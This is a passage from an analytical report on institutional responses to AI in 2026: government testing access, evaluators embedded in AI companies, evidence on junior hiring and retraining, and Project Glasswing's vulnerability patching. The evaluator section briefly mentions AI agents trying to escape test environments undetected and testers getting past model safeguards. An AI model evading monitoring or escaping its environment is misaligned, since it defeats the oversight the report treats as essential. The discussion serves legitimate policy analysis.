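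The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the first newspaper report of the request and the report of its reversal. AISI had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that it lacked Anthropic's latest model, so it was probably without access for longer.

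Testers who depend on a company for access to its next model could also be reluctant to criticise it. AISI's alarming cyber results are only weak evidence against this, because a finding that a model is extremely capable needn't hurt its developer, and in this case OpenAI had said much the same. A better sign is that in December 2025 AISI reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

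Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that it gave governments access to models years before any law did. The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand access only in August 2026, when AISI had already been testing unreleased models for about two years. Developers also gave AISI versions without safeguards, and Anthropic gave it a newer version of a model it had already tested. A hostile company might comply with a legal demand much more slowly.

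This is a good defence of Britain's approach in 2023, when waiting for a law would have meant years without tests. It is a weaker reason for still having no legal power three years later, since a government can pass a law and keep cooperating. But a British law might not have prevented the September interruption, because American companies would still have had to choose between two governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI also do more work that doesn't require early access, such as supporting British testing companies and researching how to verify what AI agents have done.

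### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety institutes usually see a model when it is nearly finished, but several of the 2026 accidents happened during training or internal testing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

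An embedded evaluator could check what a company says about its own safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. If a company claims that its monitoring catches any agent that tries to leave a test environment, an evaluator with access to the company's records could look for escapes that the monitoring missed. Someone testing only the finished model couldn't do this. Apollo, which does this kind of work itself, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

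In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists said evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Control over publication soon became a point of dispute. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information without seeking approval over whole reports. Companies have real secrets to protect, but to judge a model's risks,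 readers may need to know how it was trained. This matters to governments because they may learn only what evaluators are free to publish.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

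OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a reprint of a CNBC article, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which asked for less.

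## Did labour markets and workforce policy adjust?

By the middle of 2026, economists had found no sign that AI had put large numbers of people out of work, so labour ministries had less to respond to than schools did. The most worrying evidence is that employers are hiring fewer young people for some kinds of office work, though economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Firms have taken up AI gradually. Governments have mostly offered training, and it isn't clear that this helps.

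### Are there fewer jobs for young people?

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release.

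Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2%, because other jobs grew, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. Firms hired fewer young workers but didn't dismiss them more often than before, so the people most affected are those who would otherwise have got these jobs.

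The best reason to suspect that AI caused the losses is that they vary with how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its model Claude and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly worked with the model. It's hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would produce that pattern.

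Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for caution:

- When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the decline in the most exposed group halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is best at exactly what graduates learn at college.
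- Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. But they had returned to their earlier position by late 2022 and kept falling.
- In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by only about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and the smaller figure could be chance.

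The last of these matters most for policy. ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed jobs, so the 19% gap may be real in those firms but much smaller nationally.

### Is remote work to blame?

Remote work may also be making it harder for young people to get jobs. New employees need supervision and learn partly by watching others, and both are harder over video calls, so a firm whose staff work remotely has a reason to hire someone who already knows the job.

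The occupations that are easiest to do from home are mostly the ones that AI can affect. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI exposure could therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI. To separate the two, the paper uses 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken alone, either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicts that by 2025 the junior share of hires fell by about 5 percentage points more in occupations with fairly high exposure than in those with fairly low exposure. When both are estimated together, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks and often can't be distinguished from zero.

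Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same comparison with payroll data, but found that the AI effect fell only from 18 to 15 points. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment still grew more slowly in those exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, than in less exposed ones. The results may differ because the other team used CVs and defined "junior" mainly by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined it by age.

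Two other studies point tentatively to remote work as a cause of early-career workers' difficulties. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found some sign of higher graduate unemployment where remote work was more available.

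Neither AI nor remote work fits the timing well. David Deming, a Harvard economist, dates the fall in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT's release, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, so AI can hardly have caused much of the early decline. But remote work in America has been fairly stable since 2023, which makes it a less plausible explanation for a gap that kept widening until 2026. It could still explain the widening if firms were slow to notice that their remote juniors weren't learning.

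### Why graduate unemployment didn't jump

Fairlie and Wu asked the simpler question of whether more of the newest graduates were out of work. They used the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate and looked at 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, when so many people graduate at once, than in the rest of the year.

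Unemployment among young graduates was 7.3% in 2026, according to Infobae, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. It didn't rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't jump in 2026 either.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young Americans both with and without degrees. It argues that a generally weak job market explains most of the rise better than AI does, because those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

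This is compatible with the payroll results. Suppose a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and goes to work in a hotel. She won't appear in the exposed occupations in ADP's records, but the unemployment survey will count her as employed. Payroll data can show which jobs young people are failing to get at the firms it covers, while the unemployment rate shows whether they find any work. Neither establishes the cause, and a modest-sized survey could miss a small rise in unemployment.

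Studies that measure workers' use of AI, rather than their jobs' exposure to it, have mostly found small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers' chatbot use to official records of their pay and hours, and found little effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes larger effects on freelancers. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

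Together, these studies suggest that AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations but hasn't reduced employment overall. Nobody can yet estimate well how much entry-level hiring has fallen because of AI.

### How quickly did firms adopt AI?

The Census Bureau's survey is the best record of American firms' AI use because it covers firms of every size and has included questions about AI since 2023. Until late 2025, the question was whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share of businesses answering yes, weighted by employment, was 11% in November 2025 and had recently fallen by about one percentage point, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*.

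That month, the Bureau began asking about the use of AI in any business function. A builder who used a chatbot to write job advertisements might reasonably have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one. The reported share of firms using AI jumped to about 18%, then rose to 22% over eight months. Only the later rise is evidence of growing adoption, because the question stayed the same during that period.

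Other surveys give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries, in which 69% used some kind of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the small businesses surveyed used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. These businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs programme for entrepreneurs, so they were probably keener on AI than most. The surveys also asked different questions.

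Executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week. More than 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment in the previous three years, and on average firms expected to employ 0.7% fewer people over the next three. Executives may be reluctant to admit to replacing people, but these figures are small for a technology that was expected to transform their businesses.

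When firms do adjust their workforce, hiring seems to change first. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. This fits the ADP results, though it relies on owners' accounts of why they didn't hire. The work is changing as well. Just over a quarter of the employers in NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market* said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level staff used to do.

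Training has lagged behind use. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American workers had done some training in the past year, and about a quarter of those said it concerned AI, so roughly one worker in eight had received AI training. Employers report a higher figure. In Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 47% of small firms using AI provided on-the-job training. But that is a share of firms, not workers, and a firm might qualify by giving one employee one lesson. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni, 77% wanted more training and resources, and 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how staff could use it.

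### Does slow adoption give institutions more time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly. They distinguish inventing a better model from developing useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. A new model can come out every few weeks, but the later steps need not happen as quickly.

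A general chatbot can already read an insurance claim, but an insurance company that wants AI to handle claims needs a product that connects to its records and is wrong rarely enough to be worth using. The company then has to decide who checks the decisions and who pays for the mistakes, and reorganise its staff to match. It may also need a regulator's approval. A better model helps mainly with the product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and it took about forty years for most of them to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric power.

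If this is right, it is unfair to count a labour ministry's delay from November 2022, because most firms weren't using AI for anything important then. The Census figures and the small share of Goldman Sachs alumni who had fully integrated AI both support the argument.

Slow adoption gives less protection to workers whose customers can switch to AI without reorganising anything. A client who used to pay a freelancer to write product descriptions can just stop, which may be why freelance writers lost income within months. Hiring can also fall before the technology works properly, because a manager who expects AI to do a junior's job next year may leave the post empty this year. Slow adoption therefore gives more time to protect people who have jobs than people looking for one.

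It is also unclear how long the obstacles will last. AI agents may make some of the integration easier by connecting software that previously took a team of engineers to connect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote most of the company's merged code by 2026, so at least one kind of firm reorganised its work within a couple of years. AI developers are not typical, but they show that regulation and old habits don't slow every industry equally.

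### Layoff notices and disclosure

Since 1988, American law has required most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. The notices tell workers and local officials that jobs will be cut, but not why. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers on the notice form whether automation was among the reasons.

More than 160 companies had filed notices there by early 2026, and none had ticked the box. AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs. It is also possible that some companies didn't want to admit that software had replaced their staff, since they had little to gain from it, or didn't know whether it had. A firm that sacks 200 people after a bad year, and then finds that it can manage with AI, could honestly tick the box or leave it blank.

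Companies are more willing to mention AI when it suits them. American employers announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is cutting staff because it is efficient rather than because sales are poor, so these announcements could overstate AI's role as easily as New York's forms could understate it.

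In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, and how many jobs they had created or left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled jobs is a good idea, because the damage seems to be in hiring. But the bill would have the same problem as New York's form, which relies on employers to report their own motives, unless the government also collected facts such as which AI tools a firm uses and how many people it hires at each age.

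Denmark already comes close to this, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workers who used AI with similar workers who didn't. The Census Bureau deserves some credit for asking about AI as early as 2023, but its survey alone can't link a firm's AI use to the ages of the people it hires.

### Training in the United States, Britain and Singapore

American officials mostly redirected existing money. In August 2025 the Department of Labor encouraged states to use their federal training grants to teach AI skills, but its guidance added no money to the grants. They come to roughly $2.9 billion a year and help hundreds of thousands of people with everything from writing a CV to qualifying as a lorry driver.

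In June 2025 the British government and a group of companies including Google and Microsoft set a much larger target, promising to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. In January 2026 they raised the target to 10 million. The companies provide much of the training, so it costs the government little. By that January people had taken about a million courses, but some of these last less than 20 minutes. A short course may well teach somebody to use a chatbot better, but it won't train a redundant bookkeeper for a new occupation.

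Singapore spends more on each person. Since 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have had S$4,000 (about US$3,000) to spend on approved courses, and those who study full-time can get up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years. About 555,000 people took government-supported training in all subjects in 2024. Singapore built this system before ChatGPT and expanded it afterwards, so it could respond quickly without creating a programme for AI.

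All of these figures measure how many people took a course. To find out whether the courses worked, researchers would need to compare the later pay of people who took them with that of similar people who didn't.

### What earlier retraining achieved

The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits while they studied. An official evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people and found that the participants were earning about $3,300 a year less four years later. They had spent a long time out of work to train, often for occupations they never entered. Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at about $54,000 per participant.

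A later study by the economist Benjamin Hyman was more favourable. Officials had to decide whether trade had caused each layoff, and some approved more applications than others. Workers couldn't choose their official, so Hyman could fairly compare those who got a lenient one with those who didn't. He found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage shrank and was gone by the end of that period.

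I trust Hyman's method more, because people who choose to retrain may have had worse prospects to begin with. But he studied long courses with income support, and even there the gains faded. In a randomised trial of America's general job-training grants, access to funded training did little for earnings within 30 months. The programmes with the best results in trials select applicants carefully, train them for particular jobs with local employers and give them personal support. These programmes have raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in some cases by about a third, but they are small and mostly serve people on low wages.

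AI also makes it hard to know which jobs to retrain people for. In the 1990s, a laid-off textile worker could be fairly sure that nursing would still need people in ten years. Anyone who retrained as a programmer in 2021 on similar reasoning was unlucky, and officials choosing training courses in 2026 cannot predict demand any better.

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new applications in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Reviving it for workers who lose their jobs to AI would require officials to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and New York's experience suggests they could not do so. Helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would avoid that problem but cost more.

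### Income support and limits on firing

Unemployment insurance pays most laid-off Americans for up to 26 weeks, or less in some states. It doesn't help most new graduates, because applicants need a record of earnings to qualify. In April 2025 Singapore introduced its first payments of this kind, worth up to S$6,000 over six months and intended for about 60,000 people a year. Applicants must have worked for at least six of the previous twelve months, so the payments don't cover new graduates either. Singapore has separately subsidised up to 800 traineeships for recent graduates, a small programme but one aimed at the right group. Both Singaporean schemes are too new for anyone to have judged their effects on later employment.

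Some governments have restricted employers instead. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work. The EU's data-protection law has given people a similar protection against fully automated decisions since 2018. These rules require no public spending beyond enforcement and protect people from being fired because of a software error, but they don't stop a manager from replacing ten clerks with software, because a person made that decision.

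Chinese officials have gone further in individual cases. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling against a company that had dismissed a man after automating his work on map data with AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and didn't justify ending his contract. Such a strict rule helps current employees but may make companies more reluctant to hire.

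### Hollywood's contracts

American screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and won limits on AI in their contract by the end of September. The studios can use AI, but they can't make a writer use it, and they must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. They also can't count a chatbot's draft as source material. Without that last term, a studio could have generated a poor draft and paid a writer to fix it at the rate for adapting an existing work, which is lower than the rate for an original script.

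Actors won a related agreement that November, which requires studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of them and to pay for using it. The two unions together represented over 170,000 people, though far fewer were working at any one time.

This was faster than any of the new employment laws described above, and it fitted the work better because the writers knew exactly how a studio might use AI to cut their pay. A legislator drafting rules for every employer could hardly have known that. The contracts also expired in 2026, so both sides had a set date to reconsider terms they had agreed when the models were much weaker.

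It is harder to say whether the contracts saved any jobs. Studios cut back production after the strikes for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the AI terms did nothing for writers who lost work that way. Few other workers can copy the method. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and graduates who have never been hired have no employer to bargain with. Most unions could not stop an industry's output for months. Video-game performers were on strike for almost a year in their own dispute over AI.

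### Did policy lag, or was there little to respond to?

There is a good case that governments were right to wait before spending heavily. Employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI at ADP's client firms rose by about 4% between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. To set up a big retraining programme in 2023, governments would have had to guess who would lose their jobs and what those people should learn. Even the better evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggest modest returns. If remote work turns out to be the main reason for the fall in junior hiring, AI training would have been the wrong remedy. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* suggests that employers should reorganise hybrid work around training and mentoring.

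Governments can also raise benefits quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching America, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened them to people who normally wouldn't qualify. But old computer systems delayed many payments, and government auditors later estimated that fraud cost at least $100 billion. A country that plans to wait for mass layoffs before expanding benefits should at least have systems that can pay the right people promptly.

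The case that policy lagged is stronger for measurement, which is inexpensive and has to start before any harm to jobs. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, two careful teams could still disagree about whether AI had contributed to the same decline in junior hiring, largely because they had to infer AI use from job titles. Governments could have begun collecting better data in 2023, before anyone knew whether AI would reduce hiring.

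Existing policies also fit layoffs better than they fit a fall in hiring:

| Measure | Worker whose job AI replaces | Graduate whom nobody hires |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | 60 days' warning, if the layoff is large | Nothing |
| Unemployment insurance | Several months of income | Usually nothing |
| Singapore's jobseeker payments | Up to S$6,000 | Nothing |
| California's limit on AI-only firing | A human decision | Nothing |
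| Publicly funded training | Possible, with uncertain benefit | Possible, with uncertain benefit |

Older workers in exposed jobs may still need the help in the middle column. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which exposed workers could cope with losing their job, based on factors such as their savings and how well their skills transfer. They estimated that about 6 million Americans are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, most of them women in clerical work. Many young programmers, by contrast, have skills they could use elsewhere. A government with limited money would probably do best to prepare support for clerical workers now and subsidise first jobs for the young, as Singapore has begun to do.

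Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may have been the first year in which enough firms used AI for its effects on graduates to be detectable. They warn that later classes could fare worse if the use of AI at work keeps growing.

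## Did software defenders use the head start they were given in 2026?

Some did. Companies fixed many flaws in their own code, but most of the flaws that AI found in open-source software still had no known patch seven months later. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only selected organisations access to it. This programme, called Project Glasswing, aimed to fix important software before similar models spread, so it was a deliberate attempt to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It is easier to judge than the response of schools or labour ministries, because we can count patches.

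### From a found flaw to a protected user

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and build into their own products. One example is wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that wolfSSL relies on to check a website's identity, so a criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine. Several people have to act before a discovery like this protects anyone:

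1. **Verify.** A security researcher reproduces the problem, decides how serious it is and checks whether somebody has already fixed it.
2. **Disclose.** The researcher privately reports it to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. By convention, the details then stay secret for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out.
3. **Patch.** The maintainers write a correction, test it and release a new version.
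4. **Install.** Everyone who uses the software updates it, including companies that have built it into their own products.

The maintainers of wolfSSL have patched this flaw, but devices that still run the old version remain exposed. They may be more exposed than before, since attackers can compare the two versions to see what changed.

### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious (high or critical). Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

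There are two public records of what happened next, both published by Anthropic (2026). One is a dashboard with running totals, and the other is a ledger of individual findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, has analysed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and again in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

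| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | no comparable figure | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The dashboard shows 208 more fixes over two months in the autumn, but the ledger shows only 15 more, which would suggest that patching had almost stopped. The ledger may simply lag, because it doesn't name a flaw until the disclosure window has closed. Garrity suspects that AI helped to compile the ledger and that nobody checked it properly.

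The share of flaws fixed by 2 November depends heavily on which numbers we use:

| Share of | Using the ledger's 217 fixes | Using the dashboard's 629 patches |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| The 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The fair figure for judging maintainers is 12.4%, because they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, and many of the candidates are hypotheses that no person has checked. The 1.7% figure is more relevant to the remaining danger, because a criminal with a similar model could find many of the same flaws and wouldn't wait for anyone to verify them. But that figure is only a rough guide, since we don't know how many of the unchecked candidates are real.

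Even the 12.4% figure slightly understates how well maintainers did, because many of the reports were recent. By November, maintainers had had more than five months to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. The published totals don't show how many of those flaws had been patched, but only 629 patches were known across all reported flaws, so at most 39% of the 1,596 had a known patch. Some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates or mistakes, and if these were as common as in the November ledger (28% of entries), the maximum would be about 55%. The true share is almost certainly lower, because some of the 629 patches must have been for flaws reported after May.

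### Do Anthropic's explanations hold up?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The 90-day window had barely begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

Asking for patience was reasonable at that point, because the project was only 45 days old. The number of patches had risen more than sixfold by November. But by the estimate above, at least four in ten of the early reports still had no known patch long after the 90 days had passed. Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched.

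Anthropic probably misses some patches, even though it uses Claude to look for unannounced ones. But if maintainers had patched even half of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic would have missed about 1,900 patches, or three for every one it found.

The best-supported explanation for the slow patching is that maintainers were overloaded. By November, they had acknowledged 71% of the reports but patched only 12% of the flaws. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study of the project's early months by Tuskira, a security company. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they weren't ignoring the reports. But Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day, and maintainers were visibly repairing one or two. From late May to November, they repaired about three a day, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 21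 a day. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers weren't the only bottleneck. In May, it had another 827 confirmed serious flaws it hadn't yet reported. By November, outside security firms had reviewed about one in six of the candidate flaws, and 87% of the candidates hadn't reached a maintainer.

In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the queue with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports to maintainers without a person checking them first. In a trial, professional testers checked 97 findings the scanner rated serious. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, found the unchecked reports as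 good as those his project gets from people, and sometimes better.

But the scanner moves the work of checking to the maintainers, and Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with their serious reports, so the overloaded projects will benefit least. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for more use of AI, which may help to draft patches, but they don't pay volunteers to test those patches.

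### Why companies fixed their own code faster

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. Earlier in the year, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, 2026). The 271 fixes are probably the best single result of the head start. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got them without doing anything.

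Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a customer's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, so the figure shows how fast companies can repair their own software but is not evidence that they needed restricted access to Mythos Preview.

Microsoft also fixed many more flaws than before. Its updates fixed 206 in June and 570 in July (Harper, *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*), then nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The November update fixed 1,093. The average a year earlier was around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI in general for the increase, so we can't tell how much of it is due to Mythos Preview.

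Anthropic says the difference arose because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. A company can have a paid engineer who already knows the code put other work aside, and that engineer can often release the fix without consulting anyone. A volunteer gets a report about an unfamiliar problem from a stranger, has to check whether it's right, and may have to coordinate the release with other projects that use the code. The open-source licence itself isn't the obstacle, since Firefox is open source too and Mozilla has staff whose job is to fix it.

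The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because nobody has published how many flaws these companies left unfixed. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic didn't report how many of those the partners had patched.

### The case against Project Glasswing

Sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was as important as Anthropic claimed. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he says he accepted an offer of access to the model, then waited for weeks. Someone else eventually ran the scan for him, and he received the results on 6 May, a month into the head start. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity.

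Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. But curl's developers had already used other AI tools to help make 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so there were fewer easy flaws left to find. This is some of the better evidence for gradual release, because the developers had used weaker tools to prepare for stronger ones. Stenberg does think that AI tools are much better than older tools at finding flaws, and that projects that don't use them are giving attackers an opportunity.

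His experience with the newer scanner was mixed. By 6 November, he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a verdict, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. A month earlier, however, he had credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years, according to the Russian report *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). The same source gives a much better result for wolfSSL, where only two of 74 reports were false.

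Reviewers and maintainers also use different standards. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and maintainers only 51.3%. So even if most findings are valid, maintainers may not consider many of them urgent.

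Garrity is less convincing when he treats the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise mostly means that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice.

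He is right, however, that other people find the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also several times seen AI find a security bug that another researcher then discovered independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals can too, so leaving a report in a queue for months is risky.

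VulnCheck has also identified 442 publicly recorded flaws it can credit to Anthropic, and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them. This shows that most of these flaws weren't emergencies, but attackers ignore nearly all flaws, whoever finds them. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), roughly 95,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, and the number the American government had added to its list of exploited flaws that year was equal to only about 0.2% of that total. VulnCheck's rate for Anthropic's flaws is 0.45%, although it uses its own list and two cases are too few for a firm comparison. We would also expect a low rate if the head start worked and people patched the flaws before attackers learned of them.

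VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this dispute. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if people think that finding flaws matters less than tracking attacks. Anthropic sells tools that find flaws.

### Patches still have to reach users

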